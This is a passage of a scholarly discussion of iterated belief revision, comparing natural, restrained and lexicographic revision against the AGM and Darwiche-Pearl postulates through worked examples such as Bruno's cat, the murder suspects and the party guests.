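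The first premise depends on what "independent" means. Booth and Meyer would keep the belief that the animal is red because its being red doesn't conflict with its not being a bird. *Restrained Revision*, an earlier version of that work by Booth, Chopra and Meyer, assumes this compatibility, while the later paper makes it an explicit condition. But compatibility is too weak to support the second premise. In another of Liberatore's stories, Bruno takes a moving shape under the truck for a cat only because he thinks his own cat is out there. When he learns that it isn't, it seems right for him to drop the belief that the shape is a cat, even though that belief is compatible with what he has learned.

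The second premise is more convincing if independence concerns a person's reasons. Bruno believes there was meowing because he heard it, and that reason doesn't involve where his own cat was. The case of the red bird is slightly less clear. The woman wrongly judged by eye that the animal was a bird, so she might reasonably trust her eyes less about its colour. But she made that mistake at a distance and saw the colour close up. Bruno's case avoids this difficulty because he saw the cat disappear but heard the meowing, and the telephone call gives him no reason to doubt his hearing.

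Natural revision isn't justified by the idea that a person who discovers a mistake should reconsider everything she learned while making it, though someone could still use that idea to reject the second premise. A detective who finds out that the main witness lied may have good reason to start again, but reconsidering a belief means asking whether it relied on the mistake. A person who follows natural revision drops an observation because of when she made it. Bruno keeps his belief about the meowing if he heard it before he formed his belief about the cat and loses it if he heard it afterwards, although his hearing didn't rely on his belief about the cat in either case.

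### Too little information

Liberatore defends the rule by questioning how the examples describe what Bruno learns. The stories of the meowing and the shape under the truck start from the same order and both become the sequence x, y, ¬x, but Bruno should keep y only in the first. A rule that takes only an order and an input gives the same answer both times, so it must get one of the stories wrong. Liberatore concludes that the mistake is in applying natural revision to the meowing, not in the rule itself.

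This is a good reply to anyone who would reject a rule because of a single story. But if the description leaves something out, we should be able to say what Bruno needs to be told, and for natural revision this is difficult.

Giving Bruno a richer language, with further basic statements about how sound travels or how well he hears, doesn't help, because (CB) holds for any number of basic statements and any input. Whatever he learns in the street, however detailed, if he still believes afterwards that his cat is outside, the telephone call will leave him with the beliefs he would have had if he had learned nothing there. A richer language did help with Pam and Sam, whose dislike for each other could become a third basic statement.

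One could also repeat the old observation with the new one, so that the last input is "the cat is not outside, and there was meowing". Applied to the order [xy | x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y], this moves ¬xy alone to the top, which is the right result. But someone must then record past observations and decide which of them still stand, which is much of what a rule for iterated revision is supposed to do.

Liberatore's own proposal is to allow inputs of the form "if P, then A". The meowing becomes "in all cases, there was meowing", and the shape under the truck becomes "if my cat is outside, that is a cat", so the two stories now have different descriptions. Liberatore extends natural revision to such inputs, again by minimal change, and proves that the difference has no effect in this case. Starting from [xy, x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y], both inputs lead to [xy | x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y].

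Under this extended rule, Bruno could keep his belief if he received one more input before the call, "if my cat is not outside, there was meowing", because this places ¬xy above ¬x¬y. But he would have to think of that possibility while he still believed the cat was outside, and if his order ranked some indoor hiding places as more likely than others, he might need several inputs of this kind. Liberatore grants that natural revision provides no way to accept, in a single step, that there was meowing wherever the cat may be.

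## What it would take to believe something fully

In one sense, natural revision does make Bruno believe there was meowing, because he accepts it as soon as he hears it. *Iterated belief revision* (Liberatore, 2025) describes the success postulate as "fully believing the revision", and natural revision always satisfies success. Liberatore also complains that the rule "never fully believes", so the complaint must concern something stronger than present acceptance.

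There are at least four things one could mean by saying that a person believes a statement A:

- She accepts A now if A is true in every world on the top level of her order.
- Her belief in A survives a contrary input B, meaning one that contradicts her current beliefs, if A is true in every world of min(B). She then still believes A after revising by B.
- She strongly believes A if every A-world is more plausible than every world where A is false.
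- She believes A irrevocably if no input could make her give it up.

After Bruno hears the meowing, his order is [xy | x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y]. He accepts y, but he would stop believing it if he received the input ¬x. He doesn't strongly believe y either, because x¬y is above ¬xy. He does strongly believe x, the false claim that the cat is outside.

The AGM postulates rule out irrevocable belief in any statement that could be false, so the complaint can't be that natural revision fails to produce it. If A could be false, then ¬A is a consistent input, and anyone who learns ¬A must accept it and give up A. Representing irrevocable belief requires deleting worlds from the order. *A Matter of Trust* (Rodenhäuser 2014) does this for sources that a person takes to be infallible. Once every remaining world is an A-world, the input ¬A has no effect, so the success postulate fails for that input.

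That leaves survival and strong belief. The principle (CB) implies that revising by A never helps A survive a contrary input, because after that input the person believes only what she would have believed without learning A.

### Strong belief

A person strongly believes A exactly when they would still believe A after learning any statement compatible with it. Suppose a person strongly believes A, and B is compatible with A. Then A is true in some B-world, and that world is more plausible than every B-world where A is false, so A is true in all of min(B). Conversely, suppose some world v where A is false is at least as plausible as some A-world w. Let B be a statement true only in v and w. B is compatible with A, but v is in min(B), so a person who learned B would stop believing A. Rodenhäuser credits this test to Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, whose *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive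 belief revision* (2008) combined plausibility orders with a logic of knowledge and belief.

Under natural revision, a strong belief in A also lasts through a series of inputs compatible with A, and ends only when an input contradicts A. If B is compatible with A, the most plausible B-worlds, min(B), are all A-worlds, so moving them to the top leaves every A-world above every world where A is false.

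It is possible for a belief to survive the input that matters in a story without being strong. Suppose that Bruno's order were

[xy | x¬y | ¬xy | ¬x¬y]

He would still believe y after the telephone call, because y is true in the most plausible world where x is false. But if he learned only that exactly one of x and y is true, he would conclude that the cat was outside and there had been no meowing.

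Unlike ordinary belief, strong belief in something doesn't always extend to what follows from it. In his actual order, Bruno strongly believes "x and y", because the one world where it is true is alone at the top, yet he doesn't strongly believe y. The telephone call is incompatible with "the cat is outside and there was meowing", so a strong belief in that would not have to survive the call. But the call is compatible with the meowing alone, so a strong belief in y would have to survive it.

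Battigalli and Siniscalchi introduced the notion in game theory in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (2002), and noted the same peculiarity. They describe a strong belief as a "working hypothesis" that a player holds from the start of a game until the evidence falsifies it. Stalnaker independently developed a similar notion, which he called robust belief.

One of their examples is a game in which the first player can stay out, which gives both players 2, or enter. If she enters, each player picks one of two outcomes at the same time. One outcome gives her 3 and her opponent 1, and the other gives her 1 and him 3. If their choices don't match, both get nothing. It would be irrational for her to enter and then aim for the outcome that gives her 1, since she could have had 2 by staying out.

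Suppose the second player is certain at the start that the first player is rational and will stay out, but she enters. If he strongly believes that she is rational, he concludes that she is aiming for 3, and he chooses accordingly. If his belief in her rationality is weaker, the surprise may make him give it up and expect her to aim for the other outcome. When she foresees that reaction, she stays out. In the second case, he loses his belief in her rationality even though her entering did not contradict it, much as Bruno loses his belief in the meowing.

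Battigalli and Siniscalchi test a strong belief only against events that can occur in the game. The requirement is stricter on a plausibility order, where a strong belief has to survive every compatible statement that the language can express. If Bruno could learn only whether the cat was outside and whether there was meowing, the order [xy | x¬y | ¬xy | ¬x¬y] would be enough for him to hold y as a working hypothesis.

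### Probability 1 and full belief

In the game, the second player starts out giving probability 1 to the first player's being rational, whether or not he goes on believing it. So a belief can have probability 1 without being strong, much less irrevocable. Game theorists in this tradition give a player a separate probability distribution for each possible situation, including those he initially gives probability 0. *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025) explains that when a situation he gave probability 0 arises, it falsifies his earlier belief, which he must then revise. He cannot do this by ordinary conditioning, which would require dividing by zero. A player strongly believes an event if he gives it probability 1 in every situation consistent with it.

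Isaac Levi uses "full belief" in yet another sense, to mean that a person no longer treats a statement's falsehood as a serious possibility. Levi (1999) argues in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?* that full belief requires probability 1 but that probability 1 is not enough. Suppose someone will toss a coin until it lands heads. The probability that the tossing will eventually stop is 1, but it could go on forever, and a person who treats that as a serious possibility is only "almost certain" that it will stop.

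Levi's full beliefs are open to correction. He calls a statement seriously possible if it is consistent with the person's current belief set. If we identify that set with what is true throughout the top level, Bruno fully believes that there was meowing as soon as he accepts it. Natural revision therefore always produces full belief in Levi's sense, which concerns what a person treats as settled now and leaves open what she would believe after a surprise.

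### When natural revision produces strong belief

What Liberatore finds missing is acceptance of the meowing wherever the cat may be, and strong belief is a natural way to make this precise. Natural revision does sometimes produce it. Suppose that A is true in some worlds and false in others. After a person revises by A, she strongly believes A if and only if one of these conditions held beforehand:

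1. all the A-worlds were tied, or
2. she already strongly believed A.

Either condition is sufficient. If all the A-worlds were tied, min(A) contains all of them, so they move to the top together. If she already strongly believed A, her top level contained only A-worlds, so it was already min(A) and nothing moves.

For the other direction, suppose she strongly believes A afterwards and the A-worlds were not all tied. Then some A-world w lies outside min(A). Take any such w, and any world v where A is false. Natural revision doesn't change how w and v compare, because both are outside min(A). Since w is above v after the revision, it was above v before. Every world in min(A) was above w, and therefore above v. So every A-world was already above every world where A is false, which is the second condition.

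Natural revision thus creates a *new* strong belief only when the person had drawn no distinctions among the worlds where the input is true. The first thing someone learns after complete ignorance always meets this condition. This is why the order of events mattered so much to Bruno. When he heard the meowing before he had any opinion about the cat, all the worlds were tied, and he came to believe strongly in the meowing. When he already believed that the cat was outside, xy was above ¬xy, so he did not come to believe strongly in the meowing. From the order [xy, x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y], he can come to believe an input strongly only if it implies that the cat is outside or implies that it isn't.

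Even this exception does not help a belief survive contrary inputs. If all the A-worlds were tied before the revision, they make up the whole top level afterwards, so any input that contradicts the person's new beliefs also contradicts A.

Baltag and Smets (2011), in *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth*, describe natural revision as "barely believing" what one hears. Their example is Charles, a pollster who expects Mary to vote Democrat. If he is wrong about that, he thinks it more likely that she won't vote than that she will vote Republican:

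[Democrat | no vote | Republican]

He then hears a rumour that she won't vote Democrat. The two worlds where the rumour is true are not tied, so natural revision moves only the more plausible one:

[no vote | Democrat | Republican]

Charles now believes the rumour, but if he learned that Mary was going to vote after all, he would drop it at once and expect her to vote Democrat. This is a defensible way to treat a rumour. Rodenhäuser suggests a similar treatment for a television documentary that claims to show tigers in the Amazon, and reserves stronger kinds of acceptance for an article in *Nature* or for seeing the tigers oneself. By that standard, Bruno should more firmly believe what he clearly heard himself.

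Strong belief may be too much to ask for, because it has to survive false inputs that nobody may ever receive. Baltag and Smets also studied *safe belief*, which is a weaker requirement for a true statement. A person safely believes A if she would go on believing it whatever *true* statement she learned next. In terms of the order, A must hold in every world at least as plausible as the actual one. The actual world in Bruno's story is ¬xy, and x¬y is above it, so he doesn't safely believe that there was meowing, and the telephone call, a true input, removes the belief.

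The condition for producing safe belief resembles the one for strong belief. If A is true, natural revision by A produces safe belief in A only when the actual world is in min(A) or the person already safely believed A. Otherwise the actual world stays where it was, still below or level with some world where A is false. Bruno's belief would have been safe if the cat really had been outside, because the actual world would then have been xy. Natural revision therefore meets the weaker standard of safe belief as long as the person's current assumptions are correct, but the counterexamples concern cases where they are wrong.

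### Hearing it again

In ordinary life, people become surer of something when others confirm it, but under natural revision they can't. Boutilier proved that an input a person already believes leaves her plausibility order unchanged, so she becomes no surer however many times it is confirmed.

A good rule need not always respond to repetition. Rodenhäuser requires every way of accepting information to be *idempotent*, meaning that receiving the same statement twice from the same source has the same effect as receiving it once. This is reasonable for a single source, since a newspaper does not provide new evidence by printing the same story twice. Lexicographic revision, which places every A-world above every other world, is idempotent too.

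Rodenhäuser shows that, as long as some A-world remains in the order, natural revision by A changes nothing exactly when the person already believes A, whereas lexicographic revision by A changes nothing exactly when she already *strongly* believes it. So if Bruno had believed a rumour about the meowing and then heard it clearly himself, lexicographic revision would still change his order, but natural revision would leave it unchanged, however good the later evidence for the meowing was.

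The repetition result covers inputs about the world, the only kind considered here. Inputs about your own beliefs can behave differently. An infallible source might tell you that it is raining and that you don't know it. Once you accept this, you know that it is raining, which makes the sentence false, so hearing it again is not a simple repetition.

### Building a strong belief case by case

Although repeating y has no effect, Bruno could come to believe y strongly by accepting more specific statements. Suppose that he has heard the meowing and his order is [xy | x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y]. He now revises by "the cat is not outside, and there was meowing". This statement is true in only one world, which moves to the top:

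[¬xy | xy | x¬y | ¬x¬y]

Both y-worlds are above both ¬y-worlds, so he strongly believes that there was meowing. He has also come to believe that the cat is not outside, for which he has no evidence at this stage. He can correct that by revising by x:

[xy | ¬xy | x¬y | ¬x¬y]

He again believes that the cat is outside, and he still strongly believes that he heard meowing. If the telephone rings now, ¬xy moves to the top and he keeps his belief about the meowing.

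The same method works for any statement A and any starting order. We go through the levels from the bottom up, and at each one that contains A-worlds, we revise by a statement true in exactly the A-worlds at that level. This moves each group to the top in turn, so all the A-worlds end up above the others, in their old order. Lexicographic revision by A produces the same order in one step, while natural revision may need as many steps as there are levels with A-worlds. With ten basic statements, each one is true in 512 worlds, so if there are no ties, the method takes 512 inputs.

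On the way to believing y strongly, Bruno must pass through a belief he has no reason to hold. He starts with x¬y above ¬xy and has to reverse them. Under natural revision, a world can overtake another only by moving to the top level without it, so ¬xy must be at the top at some point. Natural revision never creates new ties, so only worlds that were tied with ¬xy from the start can share that level. The only such world is ¬x¬y. The cat is not outside in either world, so at that point Bruno must believe that it is not outside.

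This makes it hard to see the method as a way of *learning* that there was meowing. An input is supposed to represent something a person has come to accept, but nobody has told Bruno that the cat is indoors. If someone asked him between the two steps where to look for the cat, he would send them to the station.

### Which orders a person can reach

Liberatore studies this kind of possibility in general. Most work on iterated revision asks what a rule must do with a given input. The 2025 paper asks which orders some sequence of inputs could produce, and defines a number of "abilities" accordingly. A rule is

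- *learnable* if it can turn total ignorance, with all worlds tied, into any order;
- *damascan* if it can completely reverse any order;
- *equating* if, from any order, it can make any two worlds tied;
- *plastic* if it can turn any order into any other in which the worlds are not all tied;
- *dogmatic* if, from any order, it can reach any order of the form [F | ¬F], with all the F-worlds tied at the top and all the others tied below.

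The name "damascan" refers to a complete change of mind, like Paul's on the road to Damascus. Severe revision moves min(A) to the top, as natural revision does. It also merges what remains of the levels, from the old top down to the one that contained min(A), into a single level.

| Ability | Natural revision | Full meet revision | Severe revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | yes | no | yes |
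| Damascan | yes | no | yes |
| Equating | no | yes | yes |
| Plastic | no | no | yes |
| Dogmatic | no | yes | yes |

Natural revision never merges levels, so it can't make two worlds tied once they differ in plausibility. All the negative results follow from this. The positive results come from revising by the levels of the desired order one at a time, starting with the lowest. This works whenever each level of the desired order lies within a single level of the current one. A person can therefore get from one order to another by natural revision if and only if this condition holds.

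Lexicographic revision and restrained revision, which also breaks existing ties in favour of the input, have the same abilities as natural revision. They never merge levels either, and all three rules agree on any input whose worlds are all tied. So natural revision, which supposedly never produces full belief, can reach exactly the same orders as lexicographic revision, which produces strong belief at every step. Natural revision differs from the others in which inputs a person would have to receive to reach a given order.

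It also follows that the slogan is false if "never" means that a person can't form a strong belief. From any starting order, some sequence of natural revisions produces a strong belief in any consistent statement. Dogmatic states are harder to reach, because all the F-worlds must be tied with each other, and so must all the other worlds. Starting from total ignorance, Bruno reaches a dogmatic state with his first input, since learning x gives [xy, x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y]. After he hears the meowing, he can't return to that state, because xy and x¬y will never be tied again.

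Liberatore describes a dogmatic person as one who rejects every alternative completely, but a belief that is dogmatic in the formal sense can still be revoked. Suppose Bruno is in the order just given, where his belief in x is strong and as dogmatic as the definition allows. If he learns that the cat is not outside, natural revision puts both ¬x-worlds on top and reverses the order in a single step.

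The abilities depend only on whether a suitable sequence exists, however long or contrived. Liberatore acknowledges this and suggests that the number of revisions could also count in deciding whether a rule suits an application, because a long sequence may be justified for a complete change of mind but not for a minor one. Bruno's change is minor, since he only needs to take in one sound that he heard clearly.

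## Repairs that keep the AGM framework

Bruno would have kept his belief in the meowing if, on hearing it, he had also ranked ¬xy above ¬x¬y. AGM allows this because it fixes only the top level of the new order. The mildest repair of natural revision therefore keeps the AGM postulates and adds conditions on the levels below. Darwiche and Pearl criticised natural revision and, in the same work, proposed the best-known such conditions, but natural revision satisfies all of them.

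### The Darwiche-Pearl postulates

Darwiche and Pearl compare what a person believes after learning A and then B with what she would have believed after learning B alone:

- (C1) If B implies A, then K ∗ A ∗ B = K ∗ B. A more specific report makes an earlier, vaguer one redundant.
- (C2) If B implies ¬A, then K ∗ A ∗ B = K ∗ B. A later report that contradicts an earlier one cancels it.
- (C3) If A ∈ K ∗ B, then A ∈ K ∗ A ∗ B. If B alone would have led her to believe A, she still believes A when she learned A first.
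- (C4) If ¬A ∉ K ∗ B, then ¬A ∉ K ∗ A ∗ B. If B alone would not have led her to reject A, learning A first does not lead her to reject it either.

Given the AGM postulates, each of these is equivalent to a condition on how the order changes when she learns A:

- (CR1) Two worlds where A is true keep their relative order.
- (CR2) Two worlds where A is false keep their relative order.
- (CR3) If an A-world was more plausible than a world where A is false, it remains more plausible.
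- (CR4) If an A-world was at least as plausible as a world where A is false, it remains at least as plausible.

So A-worlds can rise relative to the other worlds but can never fall, and nothing else changes.

Natural revision meets these conditions. It moves only the worlds in min(A), which were already above the remaining A-worlds, so the order among A-worlds stays the same, as does the order among worlds where A is false. Each A-world either moves to the top, above every world where A is false, or stays where it was. Booth and Meyer point out that lexicographic revision, which raises every A-world above every world where A is false, is the opposite extreme among the rules that satisfy the four postulates.

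Of the four postulates, (C2) does the most to preserve beliefs. Jin and Thielscher show that full meet revision, which discards all old beliefs when the input contradicts them, satisfies (C1), (C3) and (C4) but violates (C2). Suppose Bruno believes only that the cat is outside, or there was meowing, or both. He learns that the cat is outside, and then that it is not. If he had learned only that the cat is not outside, he would have concluded that there was meowing. (C2) therefore requires him to conclude this now, but full meet revision leaves him believing only that the cat is not outside.

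The same example shows why the postulates have to apply to orders. Suppose Ann starts out believing only that the cat is outside or there was *no* meowing. After she and Bruno both learn x, they have the same beliefs, namely x and its consequences. If a person's new beliefs depended only on her old beliefs and the input, Ann and Bruno would then have to respond to ¬x in the same way. But (C2) requires Bruno to conclude that there was meowing and Ann to conclude that there was none. Darwiche and Pearl's first version, from 1994, conflicted with AGM in this way. According to *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2019), the 1997 version removed the conflict by revising a state that contains more than a belief set.

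### Independence

Jin and Thielscher explain why the four postulates don't exclude natural revision. The postulates protect conditional beliefs that a person already has, or prevent her from acquiring certain unwanted ones, but none requires her to form a new conditional belief. When Bruno hears the meowing, he ought to form the conditional belief that even if the cat is not outside, there was meowing.

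They say that a person's belief in B *depends* on A if she would stop believing B on learning that A is false. Under natural revision, Bruno's belief in the meowing depends on his belief about the cat as soon as he forms it, although nothing he knows connects the two. (C2) already prevents the reverse problem. If an old belief would have survived learning that A is false, it also survives when the person first learns A and then learns that A is false.

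Jin and Thielscher therefore added a postulate they call Independence, which Booth and Meyer found separately and call (P):

(P) If ¬A ∉ K ∗ B, then A ∈ K ∗ A ∗ B.

If learning B alone would not have made the person reject A, then she keeps A when she learns A first and B afterwards. This combines the weak condition of (C4) with the strong conclusion of (C3), so it implies both. On the order, it amounts to this:

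(PR) If an A-world v was at least as plausible as a world w where A is false, then v is strictly more plausible than w after revision by A.

To see that (P) implies (PR), let B be a statement true only in v and w. Since v was at least as plausible as w, learning B alone would not have led the person to reject A. By (P), she believes A after learning A and then B, so v must now be strictly more plausible than w. For the converse, suppose that learning B alone would have left A possible. Then one of the most plausible B-worlds is an A-world. It was at least as plausible as every B-world where A is false, so by (PR) it is more plausible than all of them once she has learned A. The most plausible B-worlds are then all A-worlds, so she still believes A after learning B.

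Bruno's case shows that natural revision violates (P). Before he heard anything, learning that the cat was not outside would have left him with no opinion about the meowing. So (P) requires him to keep believing in the meowing after the telephone call, but under natural revision he stops.

We can also count what each condition excludes. When Bruno hears the meowing in the order [xy, x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y], AGM permits thirteen new orders, and the Darwiche-Pearl postulates reduce these to four:

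- [xy | x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y], with one changed pair
- [xy | x¬y | ¬xy | ¬x¬y], with two
- [xy | x¬y, ¬xy | ¬x¬y], with three
- [xy | ¬xy | x¬y | ¬x¬y], with four

Natural revision produces the order with one changed pair, which is the only one of the four orders that (P) excludes. In the other three, ¬xy is above ¬x¬y, so the belief in the meowing remains after the call.

Booth and Meyer find it surprising that Darwiche and Pearl never considered (P), since it gives the right answer about the red bird and is satisfied by the one concrete rule Darwiche and Pearl proposed. Booth and Meyer call a rule *admissible* if it satisfies AGM, (C1), (C2) and (P), and if logically equivalent inputs always lead to the same order. The last requirement fixes a gap in Darwiche and Pearl's version, which requires only that equivalent inputs lead to the same beliefs. Under that version, a person could have different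 orders after learning "p" than after learning "not not p", and so hold different beliefs after the next input.

Admissible rules also let a person become surer of what she already believes. If Bruno has the order [xy | x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y] and hears the meowing again, (PR) requires him to separate the two tied worlds, so he would now keep his belief after the call. Friedman and Halpern's complaint about repeated information therefore doesn't apply to these rules in general.

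### Restrained revision

Any admissible rule must move min(A) to the top, because of AGM, and break every tie between an A-world and a world where A is false, because of (PR). *Restrained revision*, which Booth and colleagues introduced in 2005, makes only these changes. In the rest of the order, a world that was strictly more plausible than another stays that way, and a level that contains both A-worlds and worlds where A is false splits in two, with the A-worlds above. It is the most conservative admissible rule because every other one makes all of its changes and more.

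When Bruno hears the meowing, restrained revision breaks both ties and gives the order with two changed pairs:

[xy | x¬y | ¬xy | ¬x¬y]

The telephone call then moves ¬xy to the top:

[¬xy | xy | x¬y | ¬x¬y]

He believes that the cat is not outside and that there was meowing, but this required changing one more pair than natural revision did. He keeps the belief after the call even though it was not a strong one.

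Booth and Meyer show that the rule is natural revision with a preliminary step. In this step, the person breaks ties in favour of A but keeps every strict comparison. Odile Papini had already studied the operation as a kind of backwards revision, in which the old order takes priority over the new information. It need not make the person believe A, so natural revision by A follows. Suppose Bruno's order is [xy | ¬xy | x¬y, ¬x¬y] and he learns that the cat is not outside. The two steps are:

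- Break ties in favour of ¬x: [xy | ¬xy | ¬x¬y | x¬y]
- Revise naturally by ¬x: [¬xy | xy | ¬x¬y | x¬y]

After the tie-breaking he still believes that the cat is outside. But in the meowing case, the tie-breaking makes the whole change, because it leaves only xy at the top and natural revision has nothing left to move.

The rules also differ in when they ignore an earlier input. Natural and restrained revision both give K ∗ A ∗ B = K ∗ (A ∧ B) or K ∗ A ∗ B = K ∗ B. By (CB), natural revision ignores A whenever learning A would make the person reject B. Restrained revision ignores A only if learning B would also make her reject A. Booth and Meyer say that A and B *counteract* when each would exclude the other in this way. Hearing the meowing convinced Bruno that the cat was not indoors, but learning that it was indoors would not have convinced him that there was no meowing. The two inputs don't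 counteract, so under restrained revision he keeps both.

The protection fails when the old order was not neutral. In the variant where Bruno starts from [xy, x¬y | ¬x¬y | ¬xy], the two worlds with the cat indoors aren't tied, so restrained revision doesn't reorder them. He ends up believing that there was no meowing, as he does under natural revision.

A worse case arises when the input that needs protecting is a correction. Suppose Bruno hears the meowing, then discovers that the sound was only a squeaking door, and then receives the call. Starting from [xy, x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y], restrained revision gives:

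- After y: [xy | x¬y | ¬xy | ¬x¬y]
- After ¬y: [x¬y | xy | ¬xy | ¬x¬y]
- After ¬x: [¬xy | x¬y | xy | ¬x¬y]

Bruno again believes that there was meowing, although he learned that there wasn't and has heard nothing since to change his mind. The initial report broke the tie between the two indoor worlds, and the correction could not reverse that. Booth and Meyer prove a general version of this result and list it among the rule's preservation properties. If a person rejects B, and neither learning A nor learning ¬A would change that, then learning A, then ¬A, then B leaves her with the same beliefs as learning A, then B. It is hard to see why anyone would want to preserve a retracted report. Natural revision does better here, since it leaves Bruno with no opinion about the meowing.

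### The murder and the schoolboys

Darwiche and Pearl considered a further postulate and rejected it. Booth and Meyer call it (D):

(D) If A and B counteract, then ¬A ∈ K ∗ A ∗ B.

Their reason was a murder case. Detectives believe that either John or Mary committed a murder, but not both. They receive persuasive evidence against John, and then persuasive evidence against Mary. Darwiche and Pearl think that they should conclude that both were involved. Write j for "John did it" and m for "Mary did it", and suppose the detectives start with the two single-culprit worlds tied on top. Restrained revision gives:

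- At the start: [j¬m, ¬jm | jm, ¬j¬m]
- After the evidence against John: [j¬m | ¬jm | jm | ¬j¬m]
- After the evidence against Mary: [¬jm | j¬m | jm | ¬j¬m]

The detectives conclude that Mary did it and John didn't, as (D) requires. Booth and Meyer prove that restrained revision is the only admissible rule that satisfies (D). Anyone who agrees with Darwiche and Pearl about the murder must therefore give up restrained revision, but can keep (P).

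Booth and Meyer answer with a case in which (D) gives the right result. A visitor to a wildlife park sees clearly that an animal is red. A local man tells her that if it is red, it is a bird. The animal comes closer and is plainly not a bird. She should keep believing that it is red and stop believing what the man told her. Restrained revision gives this result, but lexicographic revision would make her doubt the colour because the man spoke after she saw it.

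They then change the story so that the animal only *seemed* red from a distance and the remark came from an expert on birds. Now it is reasonable to conclude that the animal isn't red. The initial belief and the two inputs are the same as before, so a rule that represents both stories by the same order has to get one of them wrong. The murder story also has two versions that fit the same order, [j¬m, ¬jm | jm, ¬j¬m]. If the victim died from a single shot, the detectives have good reason to keep believing in a single culprit, and the evidence against Mary clears John. If they merely assumed that there was one culprit, evidence against both suspects is a reason to drop the assumption.

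Restrained revision has more trouble with a case that an anonymous referee suggested to Booth and Meyer. A teacher believes that one of the boys in her class won a mathematics competition. She interviews the boys in turn, and each tells her that either he or one of the girls won. She is willing to believe them all. With two boys and one girl, there are three possible winners, and her order changes like this:

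- At the start: [boy 1, boy 2 | girl]
- Boy 1 says that he or the girl won: [boy 1 | boy 2 | girl]
- Boy 2 says that he or the girl won: [boy 2 | boy 1 | girl]

She concludes that the last boy she spoke to won. But boy 1's statement rules out boy 2, and only a win by the girl fits everything she has heard. Adding more boys makes no difference, because each statement is compatible with the belief that a boy won. Restrained revision preserves all of a person's initial beliefs as long as no single input contradicts them, even if the inputs together do. Natural revision has the same property and gives the same answer here, so the repair doesn't help in this case.

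Booth and Meyer give a simpler version. Someone learns that an animal is red, and then hears repeatedly that if it is red it is a bird, and that it is not a bird. However many times she hears this pair, she goes on believing that the animal is red. Booth and Meyer find this unreasonable if each pair comes from a different source, but less clearly so if a single source keeps repeating itself. They conclude that no admissible rule suits every situation, and that a person's state should contain more than one order of worlds, perhaps a second order to guide changes in the first. They admit that the problem would recur, since the richer state would need a rule of its own.

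### No suspended judgement

Restrained revision never leaves a person undecided about the last input but one. Booth and Meyer state this as property (U):

(U) If ¬A ∉ K ∗ A ∗ B, then A ∈ K ∗ A ∗ B.

After restrained revision by A, no level contains both A-worlds and worlds where A is false. Whatever B the person learns next, the most plausible B-worlds all come from one level, so A is true in all of them or false in all of them. Lexicographic revision has the same property. Booth and Meyer consider (U) a virtue because a person then keeps the earlier input whenever it is consistent with her new beliefs.

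Restrained revision is less attractive when the detectives are as confident in the evidence against John as in their belief that there was only one culprit. When they receive the evidence against Mary, they can't keep both, and it seems reasonable for them to accept that Mary did it and leave open whether John did too. An admissible rule could allow this by producing the order [j¬m | ¬jm, jm | ¬j¬m] after the evidence against John. Restrained revision can't produce this order because it has a tie between a world where John is guilty and one where he is innocent.

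Booth and Chandler describe a case in which suspending judgement also seems permissible, though the case counts against more than (U). You believe that the organisers have called off a party, so neither Pam nor Sam will be there. You also know that the two sometimes avoid each other, but not whether they are getting on now. You learn that Pam will be at the party, and then that Sam will be. Booth and Chandler think you may now suspend judgement about whether Pam will be there.

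Restrained revision requires you to believe that both Pam and Sam are coming, but so does every rule that satisfies AGM. After you learned about Pam, you had no opinion about Sam, so the news about Sam contradicted nothing you believed. Preservation therefore requires you to keep all your beliefs, including the one about Pam. So the example is an objection to preservation, like Stalnaker's story about the composers.

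### Alice and Bob

Some losses occur under every rule that satisfies the Darwiche-Pearl postulates, with or without Independence. *Parallel Belief Revision* (Delgrande and Jin, 2012) gives the example of a party you know nothing about. A reliable source tells you that Alice and Bob were both there. Later you learn that Alice was not. Unless you think their attendance was connected, you should still believe that Bob was there.

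Write a for "Alice was there" and b for "Bob was there". The initial report leads to the order

[ab | a¬b, ¬ab, ¬a¬b]

The three lower worlds were tied at the start. The input "a and b" is false in all of them, so (C2) requires them to stay tied. When you learn ¬a, the most plausible worlds are ¬ab and ¬a¬b, so you have no opinion about Bob. Independence doesn't help, because it protects an input only if the later input leaves it possible, and ¬a contradicts "a and b". Delgrande and Jin point out that the same loss would occur with a conjunction of any size. If someone with no other beliefs accepts a database as one long conjunction and then learns that a single entry is wrong, she loses every other entry.

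The relevance axiom that Rohit Parikh proposed in 1999 would prevent such losses in many cases. If a person's beliefs divide into parts that have no basic statements in common, an input about one part should leave the others unchanged. Suppose Bruno believes that the cat is outside and that there was meowing. He learns that the cat is not outside but there was meowing, and then learns that there was no meowing. By Parikh's axiom, he should still believe that the cat is not outside. But by (C2), he should respond to the second input as if he had never received the first, and in that case the axiom requires him to keep his original belief that the cat is outside. Aravanis and colleagues prove that each of the four Darwiche-Pearl postulates conflicts with the axiom for some orders, and that Independence does too, since it implies (C3) and (C4).

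One response is to weaken (C2). Chandler and Booth (2025), in *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*, mention a proposal by Samir Chopra and colleagues to apply (C2) only when the later input is exactly the negation of the earlier one. This would allow you to keep your belief about Bob but wouldn't require it.

Delgrande and Jin prefer to keep (C2) for single inputs. They ask why learning A should give a person a reason to reorder the worlds where A is false if it gives her none to reorder the worlds where A is true. (C2) also sometimes gives the right answer. If one informant told you about both guests and was wrong about Alice, you may well stop trusting everything he said. They think the example goes wrong because it treats two pieces of information as one. Jin and Thielscher had made a similar point about a circuit with two components, where someone learns that both work and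 then that one doesn't. If she had learned about the components one after the other, Independence would have protected her belief about the one that works.

Delgrande and Jin therefore let a person revise by a *set* of statements. Revising by {a, b} leads to the same beliefs as revising by "a and b", but to a different order. Their main condition is that if she later learns that some members of the set are false, she keeps the others whenever that is consistent. For the party, this leaves three possible orders:

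[ab | a¬b | ¬ab | ¬a¬b]
[ab | a¬b, ¬ab | ¬a¬b]
[ab | ¬ab | a¬b | ¬a¬b]

In each of them, you still believe that Bob was there after learning that Alice wasn't, and that Alice was there after learning that Bob wasn't. They also extend Independence to sets. If one world satisfies every member of the set that another does and at least one more, and was at least as plausible before, it becomes strictly more plausible.

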